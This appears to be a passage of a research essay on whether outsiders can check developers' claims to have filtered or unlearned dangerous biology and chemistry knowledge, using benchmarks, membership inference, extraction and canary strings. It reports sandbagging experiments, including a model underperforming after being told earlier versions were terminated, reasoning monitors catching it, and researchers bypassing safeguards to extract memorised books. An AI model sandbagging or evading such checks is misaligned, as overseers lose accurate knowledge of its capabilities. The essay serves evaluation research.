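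Greenblatt guessed that the filter did very little but put the chance of a big effect at 40%. That much doubt is reasonable. If OpenAI also filtered o3 and o4-mini, all three models may lack the same knowledge, and comparing them would not reveal it. A virology test may also reward skills a model can learn from ordinary biology, in which case a filter could remove a lot of weapons material and barely change the score.

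The published tests also cover only part of what OpenAI filtered. OpenAI says the filter covers all four CBRN areas, but every test it lists under "biological and chemical" risk is about biology. Outsiders therefore have even less evidence about the filtering of chemical, radiological and nuclear material.

### The missing unfiltered twin

Measuring a filter's effect requires comparing two models that differ only in whether their training data were filtered. Suppose gpt-oss scored 60% on a virology test. If an unfiltered version scored 62%, the filter had almost no effect, and if it scored 85%, the filter had a large one. Anyone can download gpt-oss and test it, but nobody outside OpenAI can test the unfiltered version.

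Other models are poor substitutes because they differ from gpt-oss in size, data and post-training, and outsiders seldom know how their developers filtered the training data. Wallace and colleagues informally drew a trend line through several models, which works only if those models are unfiltered.

An outsider could learn a little more by fine-tuning gpt-oss on public papers about dangerous pathogens, and separately on papers from a field that nobody would filter, such as plant biology. If the model improved much more with the pathogen papers, it probably had a gap there. But the gap might come from the halved datasets or from OpenAI having collected little virology, rather than from filtering.

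OpenAI could settle the question at a modest cost. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and the smaller one took almost ten times fewer. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, training an unfiltered version of the smaller model would cost roughly half a million dollars, less than the budget Wallace and colleagues gave their imaginary attacker. OpenAI could publish the scores without releasing the unfiltered version, or let SecureBio test both models on OpenAI's premises. To separate the effect of the filter from that of the halved datasets, it would have to train another version with only one of the two measures.

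## What capability tests on a closed model can reveal

Outsiders can usually only query a closed model, whereas they can download an open-weight model such as gpt-oss and train it further. They can test the closed model on benchmarks that serve as proxies for dangerous knowledge, such as WMDP or VCT, and compare its scores with those of other models. If a company has removed most of the dangerous biology from its training data, its model should do badly on these questions and well on others.

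Muse Spark is a good model to examine this way because Meta credited filtering in its launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), and published detailed scores.

### Muse Spark's scores

Meta tested Muse Spark alongside GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 (an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) and its earlier open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick. Besides WMDP and VCT, Meta used the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test (HPCT) and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), two related tests from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

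| Test | Muse Spark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Llama 4 Maverick | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 88.4 | 90.1 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| WMDP chemistry | 85.6 | 85.6 | 81.0 | 77.1 | 82.0 |
| VCT | 49.7 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 41.6 |
| HPCT | 55.7 | 64.3 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 53.8 |
| MBCT | 54.4 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 41.2 | 45.1 |

Meta ran all five models itself, which makes their scores easier to compare than scores from different companies' system cards. Developers report the same tests in different ways, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) shows for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

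Muse Spark did about as well as its closed rivals on WMDP biology and VCT. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialties, and Muse Spark scored more than double that. These results are strong evidence against a claim that the model lacks the kind of biology knowledge WMDP tests. Test-taking tricks cannot explain its 88.4% on WMDP biology, since larger models that saw only the answer choices scored 50% to 55% in the Deep Ignorance study.

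Meta's test of whether Muse Spark was hiding its abilities supports the same conclusion. Meta compared the model's chemistry and biology scores with the trend across other models and found that they matched what its general ability would predict. A filter that removed a lot of biology should have pushed the model below that trend, unless the other developers had filtered just as heavily.

WMDP would not reveal a small loss of knowledge, though. Llama 4 Maverick trailed Muse Spark by almost 24 points on VCT but by only 2.5 on WMDP biology, and Meta writes that frontier models have largely saturated the test. A filter with a modest effect might lower a model's score by a point or two, but a difference that small is weak evidence because scores for the same model can vary by about as much between reports. Meta reported a VCT score of 46.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in April and 44.6% in its *Muse Spark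 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) in July.

Muse Spark trailed GPT-5.4 and Gemini by seven to nine points on HPCT, which covers dangerous pathogens, but beat both on general molecular biology. A filter that removed only text about those pathogens could produce this pattern. However, HPCT has only 100 questions, so the gap amounts to a handful of answers. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) also gives an HPCT score of 60.9% for a version in which several agents reason in parallel, which closes more than half the gap. Extra reasoning can help a model work out a missing fact, but the simpler explanation is that Muse Spark already knew much of the material and had not used it well.

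### What the scores leave open

These scores are almost no evidence of whether Meta filtered its data as it claimed. If Meta removed only detailed instructions for making particular agents, which WMDP does not ask for, the filter could have worked perfectly and left the WMDP score near 88%. The scores also don't prove that the documents behind the WMDP questions stayed in the training data, because a strong model can sometimes infer what a filter has removed.

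Meta also ran tests closer to real attacks, which are relevant to a narrower filter. It wrote 44 tasks with Faculty, a British AI company, and outside specialists, based on obstacles that would otherwise stop someone from making or using a chemical or biological weapon. The models had no search or other tools, so their answers had to come from training and reasoning. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it averaged at least half the points on an expert's marking scheme.

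A version of Muse Spark without safety training reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks and 8 of 16 biological ones. An unnamed leading open-weight model reached it on 8 of the chemical tasks and 9 of the biological ones. Meta used these results in rating Muse Spark "high risk" before safeguards. If Meta's filter targeted this narrower material, it did not leave the model clearly behind a strong competitor.

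The comparison is rough because the task sets are small and the open-weight model graded every answer, including its own. Nobody has said what was in that model's training data.

### How much a high score should change a reader's mind

A reader can put rough numbers on this with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence. All the inputs here are assumptions. Suppose that an effective filter leaves the model without most of the knowledge WMDP tests, and that the reader starts with even odds that Meta's filter was effective.

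The reader thinks a model with an effective filter would have a 5% chance of scoring as high as Muse Spark did, because it would have to work out most of the answers from neighbouring science. Without an effective filter, the chance would be 80%. The probability that the filter was effective, given the score, is then:

(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.025 ÷ 0.425 ≈ 0.06

So the reader should go from 50% to about 6%.

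The 5% is the most debatable input. The open studies found low scores after filtering, but they tested models far weaker than Muse Spark, and a stronger model might infer more of what was removed. If the 5% were 30%, the reader would end with a 27% chance that the filter was effective. A reader who trusted Meta more and started at 80%, keeping the 5%, would end at 20%. Under all these assumptions, the filter was probably not effective.

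The answer is very different if the filter removed only narrower material. The model would then have roughly the same 80% chance of a high WMDP score as an unfiltered model, so the score should leave a reader who started at 50% at about 50%.

Repeating the calculation with the VCT score would overstate the evidence, because a model that is good at biology in general will do well on both tests. On the same assumptions, it would bring 6% down to less than half a percent. VCT also measures something that filtering may not remove. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, VCT's questions were meant to have answers that are not on the internet. A model presumably answers them by combining general laboratory knowledge, much of which a filter would leave in.

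### Why a low score does not show ignorance

On the same assumptions, a model would have a 95% chance of a low WMDP score with an effective filter and a 20% chance without one. A low score would therefore raise the probability of an effective filter from 50% to 83%. But the 20% is reasonable only if the tester has ruled out the other common causes of low scores, which is hard to do with a closed model.

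The most obvious reason a model might score low on questions it could answer is that it refuses them. Meta left Claude Opus 4.6 out of its chemical and biological comparison because the model refused too often, and left out Claude Opus 4.8 in July for the same reason. If a tester counted those refusals as wrong answers, both models would appear to lack the knowledge. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which covers 52 models, refusal rates on dangerous queries ranged from under 10% to almost 100%.

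Leaving out the refused questions makes the score fairer but can hide a filter's effect. The questions a model refuses are likely to be the most dangerous, and a filter would target the same material, so the model might score very well on the rest even if the filter had worked. When SecureBio tested a new model before its release, it found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in HPCT and MBCT, yet scored higher than the new model on the ones they answered.

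Testers can avoid both problems with a *helpful-only* version of a model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Meta used one for the WMDP tests. Outsiders testing the public Meta AI service would have learned very little, since it refused 94.3% of the HPCT questions that SecureBio said a model should refuse. The best evidence of Muse Spark's knowledge therefore comes from Meta, not from outside questioning. That evidence is fairly credible, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its model's knowledge of pathogens.

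A model can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Meta told several models to underperform on chemistry and biology while answering general-knowledge questions normally. Muse Spark's scores on the dangerous subjects fell by about 32 points, GPT-5.4's by 41 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 33, while their general-knowledge scores fell by less than one point. To an outsider who saw only the scores, these models would look as if a very good filter had removed the dangerous material from their training data. Claude Opus 4.6's scores barely changed, falling by less than three points.

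In these tests the models were following instructions, and the effect was much smaller when they were not. Meta told Muse Spark that it had terminated previous versions for showing too much expertise, but did not ask it to do badly. Its scores fell by 3.6 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant only on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. A drop of 3.6 points is too small to explain a score near chance, but it is larger than the 2.9-point effect that Anthropic measured for its own filter.

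When Meta had another model read Muse Spark's reasoning, that monitor detected 91% to 94% of the instructed sandbagging and raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of honest cases. Outsiders often cannot run this check, because many developers of closed models show only a summary of the reasoning or none of it.

Poor prompting can also lower a test score as much as a filter does. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, tested a Chinese open-weight model with its developer's recommended prompt, which mostly explained how to format an answer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without the prompt. The weak filter in Deep Ignorance lowered the model's score on the shortened WMDP test by nine points, so careless prompting could produce an apparent loss of knowledge about as large as a real one.

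Finally, a low score may mean that the model is weak in general. Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1% on VCT, but it also came last on every other test in the table, so general weakness could explain the score without any filtering. A tester can check for this by comparing a model's scores on dangerous biology with its scores on a neighbouring subject that no developer would filter. A large gap would be the best sign of filtering that questions alone can provide, though a model could produce the same gap by sandbagging. If the developer allows further training on dangerous biology, that would help show whether the model lacked the knowledge or was withholding it.

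If a tester has done none of these checks, the chance that a model without an effective filter scores low might be 60% rather than 20%. A low score would then raise the probability of an effective filter only from 50% to 61%. An unchecked low score is much weaker evidence for a filter than Muse Spark's high score is against one.

### What independent testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, often with early access from developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. The best models first beat the experts on biology in 2024 and by 2025 exceeded their scores by up to 60%. The best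 models also did almost 90% better than the experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

AISI also found that people without scientific training could use this knowledge. In one study, non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with frontier models as with only the internet.

These results count against any claim that frontier models as a group lack dual-use biology knowledge. Readers can learn very little from them about any particular filter, because AISI combined its results and did not name the models. Its charts also show only the best score so far at each date, so a model that fell behind in biology because its developer had filtered the data well would not have changed the line.

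AISI mentions filtering itself in only one passage, which is about open-weight models. It had seen early evidence that removing harmful data could keep a model from learning harmful abilities, but thought it unclear how targeted and effective this would be in practice. AISI returned to the subject in October 2026, this time with open-weight protein models. Its conclusions there are those of Maiwald and colleagues, whose team included AISI researchers. Neither publication includes a test of the data filter used for a commercial chatbot.

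SecureBio more often names the models it tests. Its public dashboard covers more than three years and nine companies, and SecureBio reports that frontier models have passed its human expert baselines and are still improving. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model tested beat the median human expert on every task, including designing DNA fragments and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. These tasks measure how well a model uses biological tools, so a high score does not show that a particular set of documents stayed in its training data.

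SecureBio's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was more useful for judging what the model knows. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI let it test both the version intended for launch and a "railfree" one, SecureBio's term for helpful-only. Comparing the two shows how much refusals lower a score, but not what a filter did, since OpenAI trained both on the same pretraining data.

CAISI's biology results for GLM-5.2 don't show whether its training data was filtered. The test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. A model trained without virology data could confidently invent answers, as the filtered chatbot did when Rathi and Radford asked it about botulism, and get the same result as a model that knew the subject. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models it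 tested, which shows that it was more willing to answer, not that it knew more.

The most direct outside evidence about filtering is SecureBio's account of its own work. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who help to run SecureBio, write that it gave developers datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics to use in filtering pretraining data. They say this material directly informed the design of several frontier models. Their account supports the claim that filtering took place for at least some commercial models.

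Mueller and Donoughe don't name the models. They say the work reduces models' ability to help with catastrophic misuse while preserving useful abilities, but they give no measurements. SecureBio has a stake in this, because it supplied the material and licenses its tests to several frontier developers.

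## Testing whether particular documents were in the training data

Benchmark scores do not show where a model's knowledge came from, so some researchers look for traces of particular documents in the model. Most of this work grew out of privacy research and copyright disputes over whether a company trained on a certain novel or news article. The same methods could test a developer's claim to have filtered out dangerous documents.

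### Membership inference

*Membership inference* is a statistical test of whether a document was in a model's training data. Training makes a model slightly better at predicting the text it trained on. The tester therefore runs the document through the model, records the probability it gives each token, and treats unusually good predictions as a sign that the model trained on the document.

It is hard to tell whether a model predicts a document unusually well, because it can predict a routine press release well without seeing it. The strongest tests therefore use *reference models*, which are similar models trained without the document, to estimate how predictable the text is to a model that hasn't seen it.

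Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to find out how well membership inference works (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*). They measured success by AUC, the chance that a test scores a random training document above a random outside one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. With 128 reference models per test and ordinary training, in which the model reads each web page once, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest one, so there is little reason to expect better results at frontier scale.

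Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) gave the tester an even better reference model in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted 7,814 extra documents, each chosen by coin flip from a pair of similar documents. The reference model was the institute's own run of that stage, which was identical except for the insertions and therefore closer than any reference a real tester would have.

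For documents that the model had read once, this near-ideal test reached an AUC of 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, it caught only 3.8% of the documents read once, and a refined version caught 8.8%. Documents that the model had read repeatedly were much easier to detect. The test caught about 79% of papers that the model had read eight times, although that figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

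The tests that Banaei and colleagues tried without a reference model scored within 0.07 of random guessing. On *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that matches OLMo 2 training documents with similar documents from outside the training data, two common tests of this kind had average scores of 0.56 and 0.66.

These tests need the probabilities the model assigns to a given text, and many closed models return only the text they write. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, worked around this by giving a model the start of a passage, collecting many continuations and measuring how much these overlapped with the real one. On one set of Wikipedia passages, their best AUC for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was 0.64. The method worked less well on newer models such as GPT-4o. Even 0.64 may overstate the method's accuracy, because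 that set separates likely training text from outside text by date, and the test may partly be detecting the date.

### Why a positive result is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these tests cannot support an accusation against a commercial developer, however good the tests become. An accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag the document if the model had not been trained on it. Measuring that false-alarm rate requires models trained without the document but otherwise the same. Outsiders do not have the training data or training method for a model like ChatGPT, and could not afford to retrain it if they did.

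Testers have tried several substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each:

- Documents published after the model's training cutoff are certainly outside the data, but they also differ in topic and style.
- Documents from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike. But the developer may have copied the source years earlier, in which case none of them were in the data.
- Unpublished drafts of a published text look like a fair comparison, but publication changes the rest of the web.

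They illustrate the last flaw with an imaginary case in which J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and "Leo Osborne" was equally likely. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from the training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia use Harry's name.

The same thing would happen with dangerous research. News reports, reviews and textbooks discuss a famous paper on how a virus spreads, so a model could assign a high probability to the paper's text even though the developer had removed the paper from the training data.

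*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) offers one reply, a method that aims to identify a set of training documents while limiting the share of false identifications. But limiting that share still seems to require knowing how the model treats documents it was not trained on, which Zhang and colleagues think outsiders cannot establish.

Banaei and colleagues found that pooling evidence across matched pairs of documents made their test much more effective, but that the number of pairs needed depended on the reference model. With a strong reference, 13 pairs gave the test an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. With a weaker reference, the published model from before that stage of training, the test needed 87 pairs for the same chance.

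But the inserted papers also made the model better at predicting similar papers it had not trained on. For papers from the arXiv research archive, this improvement was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from being in the training data. When the researchers compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly concluded more than 99.9% of the time that the model had trained on the papers. To check for virology papers, a tester would need to compare them with other virology papers that were certainly not in the training data, and for a closed model Zhang and colleagues' objection applies again.

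Paraphrasing also weakens the tests. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on paraphrased documents and then tested for the originals. The tests did much worse, although the models had kept the content. Text that older models generate to train newer ones could likewise pass on the content of a filtered-out paper without its wording.

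### Getting a model to reproduce text

Zhang and colleagues accept *verbatim extraction* as evidence that a document was in the training data. In this test, the tester gets the model to write out a long passage from the document. A model that had never seen a distinctive passage would almost certainly not produce it by chance, if the tester tried few prompts compared with the number of plausible continuations. The tester needs only the model's ordinary text output.

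Extraction can work on commercial models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four of them the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. The Gemini run cost about $2.44 and the Claude run about $120. The method failed, as it should, on a control novel published after all four models' training cutoffs.

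These are close to best-case results. The researchers mostly chose books that an open-weight model had already memorised heavily, and in most of their experiments they still recovered 10% of the book or less. They failed to extract one novel, *The Duchess War*, from any of the four models. The models may not have trained on it, or may have done so without memorising it. A laboratory methods paper probably appears in far fewer places than Harry Potter, so a tester should expect such failures to be normal.

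Hayes and colleagues measured how often a model is trained on documents it cannot reproduce. Of the 1,000 documents that their membership test rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. They estimated that extracting even the easiest of those 713 with 90% confidence would take more than 230,000 attempts. Hallinan and colleagues note that methods relying on reproduction find only the documents a model can reproduce closely. A hazardous-data filter also has to catch documents the model cannot reproduce closely, because a model can learn a fact from a paper without memorising its sentences.

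A model's refusal to reproduce a document is also poor evidence that the document was absent from its training data. GPT-4.1 stopped reproducing Harry Potter at the end of the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues warn that it may have memorised more than they could extract. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that refusal training hides memorised text without removing it.

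### Marker strings

A publisher can make a document easier to trace by adding a *canary string*, a random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. The best-known one belongs to BIG-bench, a large 2022 collection of tests for language models. Its test files contain a hexadecimal string so that developers can find them and leave them out of training. Otherwise a model might score well by memorising the answers.

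Any developer can run this filter with a simple text search, but the canary string has turned up in several models. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce it. The GPT-4 model also recalled large portions of the code for some of the benchmark tasks. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a later blog post, adds Claude Opus 3, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

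Nobody could guess the string, so a model that writes it out without a search tool must have trained on text containing it. That text may not be the test files, because people also copy the string into blog posts and discussions about AI evaluation. Zhang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using a random marker that nobody is likely to read or repeat. The tester ranks all the markers the publisher might have drawn by how well the model predicts them. If the true marker ranks in the top 10 of a billion, the false-alarm rate is at most 10 in a billion.

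The BIG-bench reports do not mean that developers' filters failed. Dave Orr of Google said that the company chooses not to filter on canary strings and instead looks for the text of benchmark questions, which he considers a stronger method. Anthropic's case is more awkward because, according to the blog post, its public statements often strongly imply that it does filter on canary strings. If it does, a very simple filter let the string through. Filtering out dangerous biology is much harder, because dangerous papers carry no label.

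Publishers of sensitive data could start adding hidden markers to it, to test later whether a model was trained on it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes one such scheme, which reached an AUC of 0.892 in 36,000 simulated trials that did not use real models. Markers would not help with papers already online. A developer that knew the markers could also delete the marked files and keep unmarked copies, and the test would then find nothing.

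### What one reproduced passage can refute

If a developer said that its training data contained no copy of a certain paper, a tester could refute it by getting the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage. However, a model can sometimes reproduce text without having trained on an exact copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found short passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from its training data and retrained it from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages when only exact copies had been deleted, but about 1% when partly overlapping text had also been deleted.

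The passages that survived mostly had near-copies elsewhere in the data or were easy to predict, like a counting sequence. This seriously complicates a copyright claim but matters less for a hazardous-data filter, because a near-copy of a dangerous protocol is as bad as the original.

A bigger obstacle is that developers' statements, such as OpenAI's "help prevent or reduce", are rarely definite enough to be refuted by finding a single dangerous passage in the training data. A claim that all the dangerous documents were gone would be easy to refute this way but very hard to confirm, because the tester would have to rule out every such document, including ones they had never heard of.

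### How many documents a tester would need to check

Sampling can give limited support to a general claim of absence. Suppose a tester has a list of documents that the filter should have removed and picks some at random. If a share *p* of the list is still in the training data, the chance that *n* picks include none of the leftovers is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, that is:

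0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.049

If a perfect test finds none of 300 documents from the list in the training data, the tester can be 95% confident that under 1% of the list remains.

Real tests miss some leftover documents. If a test detects only one in ten, the tester has to replace *p* with *p*/10 and check about 3,000 documents. The table gives rounded figures for other detection rates, still assuming no false alarms.

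| Share of leftover documents the test detects | Documents to check to show that under 1% remain | Documents to check to show that under 0.1% remain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 3.8% | 7,900 | 79,000 |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 3 million |

The 3.8% row uses the detection rate that Banaei and colleagues measured with their near-ideal reference model. At that detection rate, the test also wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents. If exactly 1% of 7,900 documents were still in the data, the test would correctly flag about 3 of them and wrongly flag about 78 others, and the tester could not tell the two groups apart.

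Testing whole collections is more efficient, but only for catching a developer that filtered badly or not at all. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs when every paper in the collection was in the training data. If only a tenth of the papers were, the average effect would be a tenth as large, so the tester would need roughly a hundred times as many pairs. If only 1% were, the tester would need more than 100,000.

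Even if a test found no sign of the listed documents in the training data, the result would apply only to those documents. The tester would probably build the list from public collections, such as the papers behind the WMDP test, and a developer would probably use the same collections to build its filter. The test would therefore probably leave out the documents the filter is most likely to miss.

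### Refusals and output filters

On dangerous subjects, a closed model's safeguards push the detection rate towards zero, and no sample is large enough to make up for that. Meta's public assistant refused nearly all of SecureBio's most sensitive pathogen questions, and it would probably also refuse to continue a passage about growing a virus. Even if the model writes the passage, an output filter may block it. A tester who got past both the refusals and the filter would be producing hazardous text, probably in breach of the company's terms.

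Testers might avoid some refusals by asking a model for harmless parts of the same documents. A filter that deletes whole papers also removes their acknowledgements and funding statements, so if the model can recite those, the paper was probably in the training data. But models seldom memorise such passages, and the test would not work on a filter that cuts out only the dangerous parts.

A helpful-only version of the model that also returned probabilities would avoid the refusals, but only the developer can provide one. A developer willing to do that could instead let an auditor search the training data directly, or offer a cryptographic proof about its contents.

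## Claims that dangerous knowledge was removed after training

A developer can also claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Proof that a particular paper was in the training data would not refute this claim, because the developer admits that the model trained on dangerous text and says only that the model can no longer use it. Checking the claim requires testing the model itself.

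### What developers have said

Very few developers of closed models make this claim. The clearest example is one clause in Anthropic's April 2026 launch post for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic wrote that the model was less capable in cybersecurity than Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it was keeping from general release. It added that "during its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", which means trying to lower the model's cybersecurity abilities while leaving its other abilities alone.

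Anthropic did not give a method or a number in the post. It may have left hacking exercises out of post-training, penalised the model for hacking well, or used some form of unlearning. "Experimented with efforts" describes only an attempt, so the sentence would be true even if the attempt had failed.

The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview is no evidence that the reduction worked, since Mythos Preview was the stronger model in general. A comparison with Opus 4.6 is slightly more useful. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the system card by the commentator thezvi, Opus 4.7 was ahead of Opus 4.6 overall but similar to it in cybersecurity. That could result from a successful reduction or from ordinary training that concentrated on other things.

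Anthropic has made a weaker claim about several later models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it wrote that any hacking skill probably came from the model's general abilities and not from targeted training, and it said the same of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 5, as it had from Opus 4.8. Withholding training does not remove a skill, and the hacking skill grew anyway. The table shows Anthropic's published results for Opus 5 with its safeguards switched off.

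| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz, share of open-source targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| CyScenarioBench, share of staged attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

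Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged them about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking a small, weakly defended network. If hacking skill can rise this much without targeted training, a developer that reduces it in one model has to check each later model too. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cybersecurity tests when neither model had safeguards.

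Anthropic does not claim to have removed dangerous biology or chemistry knowledge from its models after training. The protections it lists for Opus 4 and Opus 5 all leave that knowledge in the models. Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The safeguards OpenAI has described for GPT-6 Astra also leave the knowledge in the weights. Anthropic described the industry the same way in July 2026, writing in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that companies today limit access to such knowledge through classifiers and refusal training.

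### An ability that was hidden on purpose

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reduced the model's usefulness on prompts about building highly capable AI, such as the design of pretraining pipelines. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, the methods Anthropic named included rewriting the prompt, light fine-tuning and "steering vectors", which are fixed patterns that a developer adds to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. Anthropic did not tell users when this was happening, and it later changed the policy.

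Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so Anthropic had suppressed its ability to do AI research without removing it. An outsider who tested this ability in Fable 5's first days would have found the model oddly weak and could easily have concluded that it lacked the knowledge. A developer could suppress a model's virology ability in the same way.

### How unlearning works

The surest way to remove knowledge from a model is to discard the model, filter the data and train a new one on what remains. Researchers call this *exact unlearning*, and it takes about as much computation as the original training run. One version that needs less computation splits the data among several smaller models and combines their answers, so that the developer has to retrain only the one trained on the unwanted document.

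*Approximate unlearning* changes the finished model instead. The developer can reverse ordinary training so that the model gets worse at predicting text on the forbidden topic. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activity toward noise whenever the topic comes up. Circuit breaking, the safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, is similar. Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word in text on that topic.

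These methods share a weakness. The developer trains the model until it performs badly on the topic, and training produces that result with the smallest changes that will do it. Disrupting the model's access to the knowledge usually takes a smaller change than erasing it from billions of weights. A low test score after unlearning is therefore almost guaranteed, even if the knowledge is still there.

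### Keeping the knowledge in one removable place

Some researchers try to make deletion easier by controlling where the model stores the knowledge while it is learning. In *gradient routing*, the training software sends what the model learns from dangerous text into a reserved set of weights, which the developer can delete afterwards. (A *gradient* is the list of small adjustments to the weights that training computes from each piece of text.)

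In *Gradient Routing* (2024), researchers trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model and routed what it learned from 20 words or word fragments, such as "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine", into a small block of neurons. They deleted the block, then trained the model on virology text again. Its loss was still 0.182 higher on the biology text associated with the WMDP test, compared with 0.032 higher on general educational text.

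Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, in these steps:

1. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.
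2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, they let only the reserved part learn from it.
3. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so that the model learned to work without it.
4. They trained normally on everything else, with the reserved part on.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The fourth step makes the method less sensitive to labelling errors than filtering is. A biology passage that the labels missed still mostly changes the reserved part, because the model already stores its biology knowledge there. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. When 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled, the model kept about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled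 amount. A filter using the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

The method slowed general learning by about 5% or 6%. It also let the researchers compare the same model with and without its biology knowledge, because both versions come from one training run.

The switchable modules that Roland and colleagues tested, called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), work on the same principle. Every layer gets a small extra module for each sensitive subject, and the label on each batch of text determines which modules learn from it. Each subject's modules can be switched on or off, so one training run with four subjects gives a developer 16 configurations. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, says it has not applied GRAM to any production model and adds that "we're not sure it ever will be", so GRAM cannot be what Anthropic tried on Opus 4.7.

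### The relearning test

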